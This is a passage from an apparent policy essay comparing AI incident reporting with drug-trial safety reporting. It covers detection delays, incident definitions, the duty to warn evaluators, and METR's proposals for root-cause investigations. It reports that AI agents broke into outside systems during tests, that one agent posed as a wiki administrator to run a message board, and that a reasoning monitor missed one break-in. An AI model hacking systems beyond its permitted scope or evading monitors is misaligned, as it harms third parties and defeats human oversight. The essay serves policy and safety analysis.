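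The EU Code fits better because it mentions cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 29 July, a day before the company told the public. It is debatable whether the limit applied, because that depends on whether the breaches were serious and whether the rule covers a model under test. One of Anthropic's three cases involved a research model that it did not plan to release. Any report to the AI Office would have been confidential, so outsiders can't tell how the companies interpreted the rule.

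In a drug trial, investigators would at least have recorded the false tip. Sponsors don't report minor adverse events to the FDA immediately, but they count them, compare the groups and include the totals in the application. AI law covers the reporting of disasters but little that is less serious. The events most useful for preventing a disaster, such as break-ins that did limited damage, therefore become public only if the company chooses to publish them.

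### Slow to find, quick to tell

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI model in the British institute's tests | From 25 July | 3 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Not disclosed | 29 July | 4 August |
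| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | Not disclosed | 9 October |

Where the dates are known, the companies usually published within about a week of learning of an incident. That is faster than the FDA's 15-day limit, and no law seems to have required it. Most of the delay came before anyone had noticed the incident. The two victims that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't detected the intrusions either. Hugging Face, however, noticed its intrusion before OpenAI did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

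A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident gives the developer no reason to look for incidents. Drug trials deal with this by scheduling visits at which a doctor has to examine each patient and ask how she has been. The equivalent for AI would be to require developers to keep transcripts and review them on a fixed schedule. Anthropic had the transcripts of its January break-in for months before it read them. In the contractor case, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. The company wrote that, after the discovery, it thought it more likely that there were other problems it didn't know about.

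Automatic review will also miss some cases. Anthropic used its three main break-ins to test a monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor caught two but missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because the model had argued so persuasively that it was in a simulation. Hazell and Shakir could estimate how many cases doctors left unreported because other researchers had counted the cases independently. Nobody has an independent count for AI, so we can't tell whether 10% or 94% of cases go unreported.

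Companies can also know about an incident and not report it. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board, and had posed as its administrator, before this became public in September. If so, a rule that set a deadline for reporting would have helped, provided it covered incidents in which nobody got hurt.

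### Nobody agrees what counts as one incident

Incident counts from different sources cannot be meaningfully added or compared, because the sources group and define incidents differently. Anthropic counts its first three break-ins, which involved six test runs, as three incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers all three in a single entry in its monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, gives the break-ins by Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 separate numbers, but puts the British institute's 19 events, which involved models from two companies, under one number. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents at four companies, using its own definition, which included faking results.

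Drug regulators avoid this with a shared dictionary called MedDRA. One doctor may write "heart attack" and another "MI", but both reports get the same code, and the codes are grouped so that an analyst can search for one diagnosis or for all heart problems. Analysts need these codes to fill in the table that gave the blood-pressure drug a ratio of 3. Coding can also obscure a harm, as it did when suicidal thoughts in the paroxetine trial were listed under "emotional lability", but a regulator can still go back to the case and recode it.

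Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows what a start might look like. It sorts the company's lesser incidents into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a browsing tool.

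These headings are sensible for one company's incidents over one autumn, but they describe only what Claude happened to do. A common dictionary would also need codes for the harm, the safeguards in place and whether a person had asked for the action. It would need to distinguish a near miss from a harmless oddity, which is harder. A spam filter, rather than anything Anthropic had done, prevented the false tip from doing damage, and a drug regulator would want to know that.

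Coding incidents wouldn't supply the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found six incidents, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, the total was seven in about 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell about 3,000-fold between July and September because the company had added a huge number of transcripts from work in which a break-in was much less likely, not because the models had become that much safer. The earlier figure is more useful because it covers runs in which the model could have reached the internet, but it still combines models of very different ability.

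For released models, the natural denominator for a rate of harm is the amount of use, perhaps measured in hours of work by agents with internet access. Developers know these figures but treat most of them as commercial secrets. Researchers can use pharmacy and insurance records to estimate how many people take a drug, but there is no such outside source for AI use. A regulator could collect the figures privately and publish only the rates.

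A low reporting threshold would produce too many reports to be useful, as happened at the FDA. The automatic first pass of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a state office that received even 1% of those would learn very little. Developers could adapt the FDA's 2010 rule by reporting individual cases of rare and alarming kinds, such as a break-in to a stranger's computer, and only rates for the common ones, with an explanation when a rate rises from one model to the next.

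### Telling everyone who is testing the same model

A drug sponsor that learns of a dangerous reaction must warn every investigator. AI developers have no similar duty to their evaluators, and events in the last ten days of July show why one might matter.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and by the next day it knew that Mythos 5 had broken into a real company. On 25 July the British institute began tests that included both models, with internet access on and the filters against hacking off. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It mentioned no other evaluator in its account, though it may have told some privately. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff contained the activity within about an hour,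 and the institute told OpenAI six days later.

This is uncomfortably like Rennes, where the next dose went ahead while the first patient was in hospital. Pushing the comparison far would be unfair to the institute, which had a good reason for allowing internet access and had told the models which systems were off limits, though not how they could use the internet. OpenAI's announcement was also public, and the institute still tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so a private warning from Anthropic might not have changed its plans. A duty to warn would work better with an agreed pause, in which every test of the same kind stops until someone has checked its setup.

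Evaluators would have duties too. Irregular ran the same kind of exercise for several developers, so one mistake affected them all, and it could see a pattern that no single customer could. It told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. That was quick for an organisation that had no legal duty to report and was probably bound by several confidentiality agreements. METR searched its own evaluations over the summer and by the end of August had found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outsider. A rule requiring that each warning go to every evaluator of the model would prompt such searches sooner.

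Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes the company has made, including a system that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The Rennes trial lacked an automatic stop like this one, which works within seconds. For software, that speed matters more than any deadline measured in hours.

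### Finding the cause

A report that something went wrong rarely explains why. On 30 July, Anthropic first described the break-ins by its models as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told during the test that they had no internet access, and they had written that the systems they were attacking were part of the exercise. By September the company had changed its mind, having found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

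The doctors testing fialuridine had made a similar mistake. In both cases, investigators had an innocent explanation that was partly true. The patients did have hepatitis, and the exercises were misconfigured.

Anthropic could correct itself in six weeks because AI allows a kind of experiment that medicine mostly doesn't. A doctor can test whether a drug caused a rash by stopping the drug, waiting for the rash to clear and giving the drug again, but doing this with liver failure would be too dangerous. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from the middle of the incident and change the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unmistakable, and then it stopped. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The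 newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their lower rate may not carry over to real systems.

The company ran these experiments on its own product. On 28 July METR published proposals for outsiders to do this work. According to The Decoder, developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth. The investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived anyone or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular stages of training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

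METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, the developer would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (September 2026) said that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done.

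The investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of these proposals. According to METR's summary, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), it excluded earlier incidents from training, so the researchers could hardly establish how training had produced the behaviour. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader, but it too was voluntary for the company.

After the deaths in the fialuridine trial, the FDA investigated, and the Institute of Medicine then reviewed the trials again and was less critical. After the Rennes trial, French inspectors had legal power to question the company. Neither inquiry depended on a sponsor agreeing to let investigators in. An investigator with that kind of power could use METR's list of questions. The state reporting laws would be a natural place to create such a role, since an office that receives a report within 72 hours has to decide what to do next.
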